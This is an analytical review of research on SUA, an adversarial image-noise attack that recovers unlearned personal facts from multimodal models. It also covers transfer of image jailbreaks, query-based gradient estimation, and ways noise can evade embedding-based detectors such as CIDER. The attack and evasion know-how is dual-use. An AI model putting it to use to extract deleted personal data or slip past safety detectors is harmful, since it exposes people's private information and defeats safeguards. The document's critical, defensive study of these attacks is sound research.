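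The audit's gradient difference model had a similar fault. It correctly answered only 0.85% of the multiple-choice questions about retained people, but it got 15.63% of the fill-in-the-blank questions about them right and scored 76% on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test. Random guessing would have scored far above 0.85%, so the model was probably failing to give a usable option on the benchmark's own questions. If noise fixed only that fault, the higher score would look like a leak of unlearned content.

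### Good guesses about strangers

A model can fill many blanks correctly by guessing common answers. As an invented example, suppose the 600 blanks are divided evenly among jobs, home towns, universities and hobbies, and the most common answer of each kind, such as "teacher" or "painting", fits 17% of the people. A model that knew nothing about these people and gave only those four answers would fill 102 blanks correctly, which is exactly the gain that Zhang and colleagues found.

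For jobs, 17% is probably too high. Liu and colleagues count 145 kinds of employment across 653 profiles, or about 4.5 people per job. Profiles may share hobbies and home towns more often than jobs, and a model can use the face to narrow its guesses.

Such a habit could come from the model's own fine-tuning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-only models in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it can't have known the authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains regularities that carry over from one author to another, and that training on retained authors can therefore appear to bring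 back knowledge of forgotten ones.

The paper treats the held-out questions as being about different people, but with ten questions per author, a random split by question would put the same authors on both sides, so the result might be partly leakage. If the result holds up, it matters directly for SUA, because CLEAR, the second benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' study, uses the same 200 authors.

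The habit could also come from the attack, which is a more awkward possibility for anyone who uses attacks to look for hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues examined Enhanced GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of 100 text tokens (words or word fragments) to put before every question. Earlier researchers had used it on an unlearned model and obtained nearly 55% accuracy on a biology test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to

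1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

and a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

On paper, then, the string has room for all the answers that it seemed to recover.

An attack string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, so Feng and colleagues tested whether a string could supply them. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, then used that model and seven of the questions to find an attack string. When they put the string before the questions for the original model, without the fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge.

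The score did rise, but the interpretation seems too strong, because the string may just have made the model better at choosing a letter. Feng and colleagues' own results with Enhanced GCG suggest this, since the attack reached 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. They don't report results for a string found with a model that had never seen the answers, which would have been a useful comparison. Either way, a higher score under an attack such as SUA need not come from what the attacked model had stored.

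The same calculation for SUA's noise gives a far larger capacity, about 1.6 million bits. Naming one of 145 jobs takes about 7 bits, and 600 such answers take about 4,300, so the noise could hold all the training answers several hundred times over. Answers about people outside the attack's training set would have to come from the model, but the noise could easily carry general information about which answers are common.

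A fixed pattern can make a model do a task it wasn't trained for. In 2018, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced adversarial reprogramming, in which one learned pattern makes a trained image classifier do a new task, such as counting squares or recognising handwritten digits. For the digits, they put each small image in the middle of the pattern and assigned ten of the classifier's existing labels to the ten digits. They didn't change the classifier's parameters, and the pattern also worked on digit images that weren't used to make it.

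Visual prompting also adds a single learned pattern to every input image, but uses it to adapt a model to a new task. In 2022, Bahng and colleagues did this with CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, learning one pattern per task without changing the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that their noise acts partly like an extra instruction. Most visual prompting patterns were plainly visible, though, and noise limited to 12/255 may be able to carry less information.

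In *Stimulating Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Wise Unlearning via UAP*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a targeted universal perturbation, a pattern that pushes images of any kind towards one chosen class, "implicitly contains class-wise information". When they added the pattern for the unwanted class to the remaining training images during fine-tuning, the model forgot that class faster and more accurately. If a pattern can carry what a model associates with one class of image, SUA's noise could perhaps carry something like "a person with a typical profile from this benchmark", which would help with many strangers without containing a fact about any of them.

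In the single-photograph result, the attack trained the noise on only one answer, which can't show which jobs, towns and hobbies are common. If guessing explains that result, the model must already have tended to guess this way, and the noise only triggered it. This is possible, since fine-tuning had included 2,400 samples about people of the same sort.

Guessing could still explain why the noise helped with the forgotten people and left results for the retained people nearly unchanged. The unlearned model presumably already guessed normally about the retained people, and only the forgotten people's likely answers had been pushed down. The model got nearly three quarters of the retained people's blanks wrong, so guesses better than its usual ones should have corrected some of them, but noise that only restored ordinary guessing would change little.

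### What is left for memory

The results on retained people rule out one version of the guessing explanation, in which the noise disguises a forgotten person's face and the model answers as it would about a stranger. If that were happening, the model should also stop recognising retained people and answer questions about them less accurately. SUA slightly raised accuracy on the retain set, although random noise lowered it.

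The memory explanation also fits both side results. If one mechanism suppresses answers about all the forgotten people, that would explain why one photograph is enough to find a way around it. Retained people have no suppressed answers to release. Zhang and colleagues' original model had also learned a lot, so there was much more to recover than in the audit.

If uninformed guessing gets 75 blanks right, the model with noise got 49 more right than a model without the facts would, or about 8% of the questions. This is a reasonable first estimate of how much came from memory, but it is uncertain because it assumes that noise doesn't improve guessing. In the audit, the retain-only model did better with noise than it had on either kind of question without it. If the same happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the share from memory would be smaller and could be zero.

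### A control that would separate them

The obvious control is to repeat the original experiment on a retain-only model, with 600 test questions and all the samples about each person on the same side of the split to prevent leakage. With that many questions, the sampling error would be about 4 points, so a difference of 8 points, like the one between 20.67% and 12.50%, would stand out clearly.

Attacking an ordinary retain-only model would not test whether the noise repairs broken output, because that model's output is not broken. The experimenter should therefore first put the retain-only model through the same unlearning, using gradient difference on the same forget set. This makes the model less likely to give correct answers it might have guessed, and may well produce the same dashes, even though it never learned the facts. If the noise then raises both models to about 20%, repair and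 guessing are enough to explain the result. If only the model that once learned the facts reaches that level, memory is the better explanation.

A second comparison would measure guessing more directly. Chen and colleagues trained some models on false answers about the forgotten people in another part of their study, and the same method would work here. The experimenter shuffles the forgotten people's biographies among people of the same sex and similar age. One model learns the original biographies and another learns the shuffled ones, with the same portraits. Both models then go through the same unlearning. For each model, the experimenter trains an attack pattern on half of the forgotten people, using the biographies that model was taught.

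For the other half, the experimenter marks each answer against both the biography the model learned and the other version. "Teacher" is equally common in both versions, so common guesses and lucky answers from a repaired model match both about equally often. Clues in the faces favour the original biographies in both models, so averaging the two models' results cancels them out. Only a memory of the particular person would make the answers match the learned biography more often, on average, than the other version.

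## What access the attack needs, and whether such noise transfers

To use SUA, an attacker needs a few forgotten examples with their correct answers, and either the model's parameters or its output scores. The attacker also needs a photograph of each person they want to ask about, because the model still has to recognise that person's face.

### How an attacker gets forgotten examples

Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could get the unlearned data. It may once have been public, or a third party or an insider may have passed it on. An attacker who has the model's parameters may have done the unlearning themselves. An attacker without the parameters can use membership inference, which estimates whether a particular example was in a model's training data, and then ask the developer to delete the examples it identifies.

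The attacker would most plausibly get the deleted information from old public data, since a person's job and home town may well stay online after one company deletes them. The attacker needs very little data, because noise learned from a single photograph also worked on other photographs.

An attacker who did the unlearning has nothing to recover, because he already has the whole forget set and presumably the original model. This setup describes a developer or auditor checking whether unlearning worked, which is a good use for SUA but not a threat.

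The membership route is roundabout. The attacker must already have an example to test, and a careful developer would want proof that a deletion request comes from the person in the photograph. The attacker could more simply request the deletion of his own data, since he has his own photograph and knows the right answers, and one example may be enough. He would then need the membership test only to check that the model had learned about him.

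That check may not work well. Chen and colleagues ran five membership tests in their audit and combined the results into one resistance score. The model trained on the facts scored 0.812 and the retain-only model, which wasn't trained on them, scored 0.799, so the tests hardly distinguished the two. They might do better on a model that had memorised more. The score fell to 0.619 after gradient difference, which suggests that unlearning can make the forgotten examples easier to identify, perhaps because their answers become unusually improbable.

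### What noise adds for someone with the parameters

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also recover answers by fine-tuning it, so the noise adds little if he only wants the facts for himself.

The noise is more useful when the attacker can't alter the copy of the model he is targeting. Suppose a company runs an openly available unlearned model on its own servers. The attacker can compute the noise on his own copy, add it to a photograph and submit that photograph like any other user. He can also give the noise to people who have neither the hardware nor the skill to fine-tune a model. This assumes that the company's copy matches his. If the company has changed its copy or never released the parameters, he needs output scores or noise that transfers from another model.

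### Estimating a gradient from scores

In the grey-box version of SUA, the attacker estimates the gradient by trying random changes. He generates a random pattern u with one value for each colour value in the image. He adds a little of u to the current noise δ and queries the model, then subtracts the same amount and queries it again. With L for the loss and β for the size of the change, the estimated gradient is

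[L(δ + βu) − L(δ − βu)] / (2β) · u

The fraction measures how fast the loss changes in the direction of u. If the loss is 9.02 with the change added and 9.00 with it subtracted, the attacker moves the noise slightly opposite to u. For small β, the average of many such estimates approaches the true gradient.

A single estimate, however, is typically almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Suppose u and the gradient both have length 1. The squares of u's 338,688 values then add up to 1, so a typical value is about 1/√338,688, or 0.0017, in size. Because u is random and has no preferred direction, its cosine similarity with the gradient is typically about that size too. A small step along u therefore changes the loss by only about 0.0017 times as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

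*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) derives the same spread of cosines for randomly rotated directions, and an upper limit on how often unusually large cosines occur. With 338,688 dimensions, fewer than one direction in ten million would have a cosine above 0.01.

Averaging over more random patterns improves the gradient estimate slowly. To reach a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the attacker would need about 3,400 patterns, or 6,800 queries, for each photograph. One step using all 600 training photographs would take about four million queries. An attacker who had the parameters could get the exact gradient by running the model forwards and backwards once per photograph. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many queries they used, so an attacker might do better by making more queries, or by searching only coarse patterns, which have fewer values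 to adjust.

The attacker also needs the score of the correct answer, even when that answer is very unlikely. A service that shows scores for only the few most likely words may not be enough, since unlearning can push the correct answer far down the list.

The table shows the resulting fill-in accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, with the FigStep jailbreak for comparison.

| Model | No attack | FigStep | Grey-box SUA | White-box SUA |
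|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, gradient difference | 3.67% | 5.83% | 7.83% | 20.67% |
| LLaVA-1.5, NPO | 7.33% | 11.17% | 12.83% | 22.23% |
| Idefics2-8B | 5.33% | 9.17% | 8.50% | 23.50% |

After unlearning with gradient difference, the grey-box noise added 25 correct blanks out of 600, about a quarter of the white-box gain. FigStep needs no scores, yet it came within 12 blanks of grey-box SUA on both LLaVA models and did slightly better on Idefics2. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

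The grey-box gain can also be explained without any surviving memory, since the 47 correct blanks are fewer than the 75 or so that a fluent model without the facts might fill. The noise also raised factuality from 0.56 to 1.24, nearly half the white-box gain on that measure. The noise seems to have repaired the model's sentences more than it brought back facts.

An attacker with only black-box access could learn the noise on a model they control and hope that it works on the target. Zhang and colleagues did not test black-box access.

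### Noise that makes other models fail

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise meant to cause wrong answers transfers between models. They assumed an attacker who places an advertisement on a web page and can't control the other images a model reads there. They learned two noise patterns on Mantis-CLIP, a public model that accepts several images at once, using 17,000 training samples and the same pixel budget as SUA, 12/255. They then added the patterns to two images in each test question and tested them, unchanged, on six other models.

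Where SUA minimises −log p, with p the probability of the correct answer, the main term in LAMP is

−log(1 − p)

which is small when the correct answer is unlikely. Two further terms push the language model's internal states, and its attention to different parts of the input, away from what they would be with clean images. The last two terms spread the disturbance to the clean images and make the attack depend less on the order of the images.

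Averaged over five benchmarks, the attack succeeded on 71.9% of questions with Mantis-CLIP and on 71.9% to 79.9% with each of the other six models. The average over all seven was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks.

Oddly, the noise worked at least as well on models it wasn't made for. Any wrong answer counts as a success, and Ishmam and colleagues give no error rates for clean images, so the other models may have made more mistakes even without the noise. Mantis-CLIP, for example, got 52.73% of questions wrong with the noise on NLVR2, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about pairs of photographs. Random guessing would give about the same error rate.

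Some of the scores given for the earlier attacks are probably copying errors. Two different attacks have identical scores on all five benchmarks for Mantis-CLIP, and one attack has identical scores for two different models.

Even if the results hold, recovering unlearned content is much harder than causing errors. Almost any disturbance can cause an error, but recovery noise has to leave the face recognisable and produce one particular answer. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* illustrates the gap between causing errors and producing a chosen output.

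This 2026 paper tested M-Attack, which makes noise separately for each photograph, on models the noise wasn't made for. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, M-Attack changed the model's description of the image in 75.28% of cases but produced the intended description in 25.66%.

### Noise that makes other models see a chosen object

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make one noise pattern that causes closed models to describe any photograph as, for example, a cat. They call this a universal targeted transferable attack. It is targeted because the attacker chooses the description, and transferable because the attacker makes the noise without using the closed model.

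The attacker starts with a picture of the target and several public image encoders, and adjusts the noise until the encoders' embeddings of the noisy photographs resemble those of the target picture. Lu and colleagues made this more reliable by using several crops of the target picture and giving more weight to the parts of the photographs that already resemble it. They also started each search for noise from a pattern trained on many different targets. On GPT-4o, these changes raised the success rate on new photographs from 38.0% to 61.7%.

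The experiment used 100 target pictures, with 20 photographs to learn each noise pattern and 30 others to test it. The closed model described both the noisy photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions were. A rating above 0.3 counted as success.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, new photographs | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
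| Average similarity, new photographs | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All three target keywords, new photographs | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| Success, photographs used for learning | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |

The noise transfers to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, though the threshold for success is lenient. Even on GPT-4o, the average similarity was below 0.3, and fewer than one in ten descriptions contained all three of the target's keywords.

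The number of photographs used to learn the noise mattered far more than it did for SUA. On GPT-4o, noise learned from two photographs succeeded on 9.0% of new photographs, compared with 27.0% for five and 42.3% for ten. This makes sense if the noise has to overpower whatever each photograph shows, which SUA's noise doesn't need to do.

The same difference makes this method a poor template for recovering unlearned content. Different encoders represent cats in broadly similar ways, so noise that several of them encode as a cat has a good chance of working on another. They have no similar shared representation of "an answer that unlearning suppressed". Also, if the noise makes a man look like a cat, the model can no longer use his face to recall his address.

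### Image jailbreaks that did not carry over

Jailbreaks are closer to recovery, because they also try to change how a model answers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model comply with many harmful requests, then tried them on other models. The images always worked on the models they were made for, but hardly ever on others. Sharing an image encoder or a language model didn't help, and neither did optimising one image against eight models at once.

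They found partial transfer only between very similar models. In one test, four models started from the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model and untrained projector, but three received additional training data. An image made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Transfer also weakened as training continued. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the score only from about 30% to about 40% once the model had completed three passes. Attacking eight close relatives of a model together produced images that transferred strongly to most of the targets.

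Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that two models can give similar answers while representing images quite differently, so a change that exploits one model's representation may not affect another. They found that projectors in particular produce dissimilar embeddings in different models. When they optimised changes to the embeddings after the projector, using only the language model, the attacks did transfer.

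They found the same pattern in text-only models. Learned embeddings placed before a request rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose internal representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. The embeddings transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning, where the similarity was above 0.9.

Since 2024, researchers have become much better at making changes to what an image appears to show transfer between models, even to closed ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether an image could change a model's willingness to answer, so this progress doesn't contradict their findings. Transfer also remains unreliable. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes earlier attacks as transferring poorly because they are fitted too closely to the models used to make them.

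### From one unlearned model to another

Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether recovery noise made on one unlearned model works on another, and Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a test. The transfer studies by Ishmam, Lu, Gupta, Schaeffer and their colleagues did not use unlearned models.

Some transfer seems likely between unlearned copies of the same original model. The copies share nearly all their training, and a short fine-tuning run may leave their internal representations closely aligned, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' Llama models. This would matter to a developer who regularly handles deletion requests, because noise made for last month's version might still work on this month's. But each round of unlearning could suppress answers differently, and noise fitted to one form of suppression might not work against another.

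The twelve related models in Chen and colleagues' audit would be convenient for testing whether the noise transfers. Trying each model's noise on the other eleven would give 132 results without any new training. The most useful results would come from the retain-only model's noise, because that model has no suppressed answers to release. If this noise helped an unlearned model as much as the unlearned model's own noise did, better guessing or repaired output would be a more likely explanation than recovered memory.

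## Why noise that people cannot see can show up in embeddings

The "stealthy" in SUA's name means both that the noise changes the pixels too little for people to notice and that it changes the embedding too little, or in too ordinary a way, for a program to detect. The pixel budget limits only the change in pixels. Zhang and colleagues warn that a defender can detect visually subtle noise in embedding space, so they added the alignment loss.

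Image noise can be hard to see without being completely invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured noise of up to 8/255 with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical. The noise scored 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. On a minority of images, the noise was visible on close inspection. SUA's noise limit is 50% larger.

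### Adding up 338,688 small changes

As a simple stand-in for one number in an embedding, take a weighted sum of the photograph's 338,688 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight by 12/255 and lowers the others by the same amount. Every change then moves the output in the same direction, by a total of

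338,688 × 0.001 × 12/255 ≈ 15.9

If he tosses a coin for each value instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the output typically moves by only

√338,688 × 0.001 × 12/255 ≈ 0.027

Both patterns change every colour value by the same amount, but the aligned noise has 582 times the effect of the random noise. If colour values varied independently between photographs, by about 0.25 each, the output would vary by about 0.15 from one photograph to the next. The effect of the random noise would be too small to distinguish from that variation, while the effect of the aligned noise would be a hundred times larger than it. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so the real variation could be quite different.

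For very small changes, an image encoder behaves almost like a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the photograph. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses this approximation to argue that random noise has only a tiny component in the direction that an attack on CLIP exploits. CLIP magnifies pixel changes before its first layer, because it divides each colour value by about 0.27, where some other models divide by 0.5. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) calculates that the smaller divisor raises the upper limit on the network's response to a pixel change by a factor of 1.91, if the rest of the network is the same.

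*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that changes of less than 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, about the size of SUA's budget, could move AI-generated images very far along CLIP's principal directions, along which its embeddings vary most. Searching for these changes took a lot of computation, so the experiment covered only a small set of images.

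Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea that many small weighted changes add up, but it is incomplete. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) notes that less linear classifiers are not more robust, and that some adversarial images exist where the network is not even approximately linear. Researchers have also trained reasonably robust networks on inputs with many dimensions. Having many pixels makes a large shift possible, but how far the embedding moves depends on what the network has learned.

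### What a denoiser left behind

In a deep network, a small error can also grow from layer to layer. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that this growth matters a lot when they tried to protect an image classifier, Inception v3, by cleaning its input. Their denoiser estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it. They trained it on 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 photographs to make each cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel.

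For attacks with a budget of 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average error per colour value from 0.0437 to 0.0164. However, the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%, compared with 76.7% on clean photographs. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error, 0.0360, but the classifier reached 36.7% accuracy with it.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal states for the cleaned image and the original. With f for the output of a given layer, they calculated

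‖f(cleaned) − f(original)‖ / ‖f(original)‖

at each layer and averaged the results over 30 attacked images. The error that remained after cleaning started small and grew through the layers. At the top it was nearly as large as if nobody had cleaned the image, and much larger than the error from random noise.

They then kept the denoiser's design but trained it instead to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs at one late layer for the cleaned and original images, ‖f(cleaned) − f(original)‖. One version used the last convolutional layer, and another used the logits. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each denoiser. In the last column, the attacker computed the noise on a different classifier.

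| Denoiser | Clean images | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 16/255 | Attack from another model, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Trained on late features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The denoiser trained on logits produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked images. It tended to subtract more than the attack had added, and it also made changes that made the image easier to classify. An image can therefore be further from the original in its pixels but closer to it in the network's later layers.

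Liao and colleagues tested only attacks that took no account of the denoiser, and they had trained the denoiser on similar attacks. SUA is a harder case because it optimizes for noise that still works after denoising.

Their averages suggest steady growth, but later measurements on image classifiers showed sudden jumps. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the difference between a clean image and its altered copy grew from each layer to the next. They used harmless edits to set a normal upper limit for each step. At least one step exceeded its limit in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly edited ones. On average, the largest jump made up about 70% of the sum of the growth factors across all steps.

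### The same effect in CLIP

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured the effect in CLIP's image embeddings. Among the conditions they compared, attacked images had the lowest cosine similarity to clean ones. Weak random noise barely moved the embeddings of clean images, as the linear example suggests.

Malik and colleagues also added random noise to images that already contained an attack. Weak noise moved the embeddings of attacked images slightly less than those of clean images, but strong noise moved them much more, and back towards the region that clean images occupy. Random noise of up to 48/255 restored a substantial part of the accuracy lost to attacks of 4/255. They infer that an attack pushes the embedding into a small pocket outside the clean region, and that strong noise can move it out of that pocket but weak noise can't.

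Much of CLIP's weakness to invisible noise seems to start in its first layers. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, took a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks and copied its parts, one after another, into ordinary CLIP. Ordinary CLIP classified none of the attacked images correctly. Replacing only the layer that first converts pixels into embeddings raised accuracy to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. The replacement layer weakens fine detail, including much of the noise, before later layers can amplify it. *Later Is Better* (2026), which studied errors from discarding parts of an image, similarly explains that earlier errors pass through more layers and so have more chances to grow.

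### Why some change is unavoidable

The language model receives the photograph only as the embeddings that the projector outputs. If the noise did not change those embeddings, the model would compute the same logits for the same question, and its answer could differ only through random sampling. Noise that recovers an answer must therefore change the embeddings, however much computing power the attacker has.

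The argument sets no minimum for the change, and the change can be small. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) examined 500 pairs of images in which a slight alteration had flipped a multimodal model's answer. The projected embeddings had changed by 5.7% of their length on average. A change of that size can turn an embedding by at most about 3 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity of at least

√(1 − 0.057²) ≈ 0.998

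For comparison, *V-SEAM* (2025) edited the content of photographs, such as the position of a man relative to a signpost, and found a similarity of 0.854 between the original and edited versions in LLaVA's image encoder, which corresponds to a turn of about 31 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different points in the network, but an answer can evidently change with far less movement than such an edit causes.

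Some attacks move the embedding less than ordinary image compression does. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) altered images to make models generate needlessly long outputs. It measured a change in CLIP's features of 0.03 for the attack and 0.43 for JPEG compression. A detector that flagged changes as small as 0.03 would also flag many ordinary compressed photographs.

A large change can also have little effect on the answer. *TIVS* (2026) shuffled the order of an image's embeddings before they reached the language model, and the number of correct answers to 48 questions changed by at most three. The language model can also reverse a shift. In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-VL describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." They read the model's internal states as if they were word predictions and recorded how high "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 entries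 in the vocabulary. The table shows the average change in its rank.

| Photographs | At the projector's output | At the language model's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack worked | 5,724 places higher | 3,754 places higher |
| Attack failed at the first stage | 3,619 places higher | 1,580 places lower |

The embeddings moved towards the target in both groups, but in the second group the language model more than reversed the movement. A detector at the projector might therefore flag attacks that would have failed anyway, which would do little harm.

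Another result in the paper casts some doubt on these numbers. Once the model had written "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, with or without the attack. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an architectural constant, but it more likely means the photographs never reached the model in that measurement.

### Telling noise from ordinary variation

A detector given a photograph from an unknown source has no clean original to compare it with. It can only compare the photograph's embedding with those of other photographs, which differ from one another for many reasons unrelated to added noise.

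Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoDetect* that noise people cannot see can still make an image's embedding differ measurably from clean ones. Clean embeddings in models such as CLIP vary mostly along a few directions and leave much of the space nearly empty. Under assumptions about this shape, they show that attacked embeddings lie further, on average, from randomly chosen clean embeddings than other clean embeddings do.

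A short calculation shows when this helps. Let z be the embedding of a clean photograph, e the shift that the noise causes, u the embedding of another clean photograph chosen at random, and m the average clean embedding. Then

E‖z + e − u‖² = E‖z − u‖² + E‖e‖² + 2 · E[e · (z − m)]

The second term on the right is positive for any noise that moves the embedding. If the shift is unrelated to where the photograph lies relative to the average, the third term is zero and noisy photographs are further from the average. But a shift of 5.7% adds only about 0.3% of the embedding's squared length, which is easy to miss among photographs that differ a lot. An attacker can also choose noise that pushes embeddings towards the average, which makes the third term negative and can cancel the second.

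How clearly the noise shows up in embeddings depends on the attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that noise made to fool other image classifiers also shifted CLIP's embeddings. The paper's simple test measured how far an embedding was from the place towards which attacks tend to push it. The test ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 94% of the time for a one-step attack and 89% for projected gradient descent. For two attacks that limit the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value, the figures were only 66% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

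### When the pattern outweighs the picture

According to an early explanation summarised in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), universal perturbations exist because a classifier's boundaries between classes have related shapes around different images, so a perturbation in one direction can push many images across a boundary.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues examined how much the image and the noise each contribute to the output of a classifier, VGG19. They ran it on the image alone, the noise alone and the two together, and treated each set of logits as a list of numbers. They calculated the correlation between the list for the combined input and each of the other two lists. This correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average.

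When random noise was added to an image, the image still largely determined the classifier's logits. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of about 25/255, the logits for the noisy image had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the image alone. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also tested a universal pattern designed to make the classifier label any photograph a sea lion. Although this pattern changed no pixel value by more than 10/255, the logits for the combined input had almost no correlation with those for the image alone and a much higher correlation with those for the pattern alone. They conclude that the pattern contains features of its own and that "images behave like noise" to it. On close inspection, the pattern contains shapes that resemble sea lions.

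The effect was weaker for universal noise with no chosen class. Noise made for a single image did not dominate at all, and its logits had little in common with those of the attacked image. Such noise works only in combination with the image it was made for.

If images act only as background to a universal pattern, the attacker's choice of training images should matter little. In a further experiment, patterns learned from photographs of places were applied to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The classifier VGG16 then put 73.4% of the test images in the chosen class, averaged over eight classes. Patterns learned from ImageNet itself did only marginally better. Plain white images and random noise were worse training material, so the background needs some of the variety of real photographs.

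SUA's noise probably does not dominate to this extent, because the model still needs the face, and accuracy on the retained people did not fall. The training objective also affects the size of the shift. Zhang, Huang and Bai trained their universal noise for CLIP and similar models to push the noisy image's embedding away from the clean one, so they were aiming for a large shift. SUA's noise only has to shift the embedding enough to change the answer.

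Even a modest shift could reveal universal noise if the shift is much the same for every photograph. Suppose that clean photographs vary along the direction of the shift by ten times its size. Nobody could then identify a single noisy photograph from its position along that direction. But averaging 400 independent photographs with the same noise reduces the ordinary variation by a factor of 20, to half the size of the shift, so the shift starts to stand out. The defender would need a good estimate of the clean average for this test, which would miss an attacker who sends only a few photographs.

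## CIDER, a detector that compares an image with its denoised copy

A defender who lacks the clean original of a suspicious image can make a substitute by removing the image's noise. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* to build CIDER (Cross-modality Information Detector), which is designed to catch images whose noise acts as a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues later adapted it to test whether SUA's noise escapes detection.

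### A drop in similarity to the question

CIDER compares the user's text with the image before and after denoising. Let t be the embedding of the text, a the embedding of the image as it arrived, and b the embedding of the denoised copy. CIDER calculates

cos(t, a) − cos(t, b)

where cos is the cosine similarity, and refuses the request if the result exceeds a threshold. A large positive value means that denoising moved the image away from the text. If denoising moves the image towards the text, CIDER lets it through, however large the movement.

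The embeddings come from LLaVA-1.5's encoders, even when CIDER is protecting a different model. Xu and colleagues don't say how they reduce a photograph's 576 embeddings to one. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. CIDER runs it for 350 steps, embeds the copy after every 50 steps, and refuses if any copy crosses the threshold. Otherwise the model receives the original image, including any noise.

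The rule is based on the idea that noise which makes a model comply with harmful requests should also bring the image closer in meaning to those requests. Xu and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful requests, five clean photographs from ImageNet, and five attacked images from a jailbreak method that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. Pairing every request with every image gave 200 attacked pairs and 200 clean ones. The attacked images were almost always closer to a given request than the clean photographs were. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off separated the attacked pairs from the clean ones.

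Subtracting the denoised copy's similarity removes much of that variation, because the request is the same both times. As denoising went on, the attacked images became steadily less similar to the requests, while the similarity of the clean photographs changed less. A significant number of requests still got past the model's safeguards with the denoised images, so CIDER refuses suspicious requests instead of denoising the image and continuing.

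### Few images and unrelated questions

Xu and colleagues tried pass rates from 80% to 100% for clean pairs and set the threshold so that 95% would pass. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5% on the pairs they used to choose the threshold, and they don't report a rate for new clean images. Those pairs were apparently the 200 described above, which included only five clean photographs. Each photograph was combined with harmful requests unrelated to it, whereas real users mostly ask about what is in their pictures.

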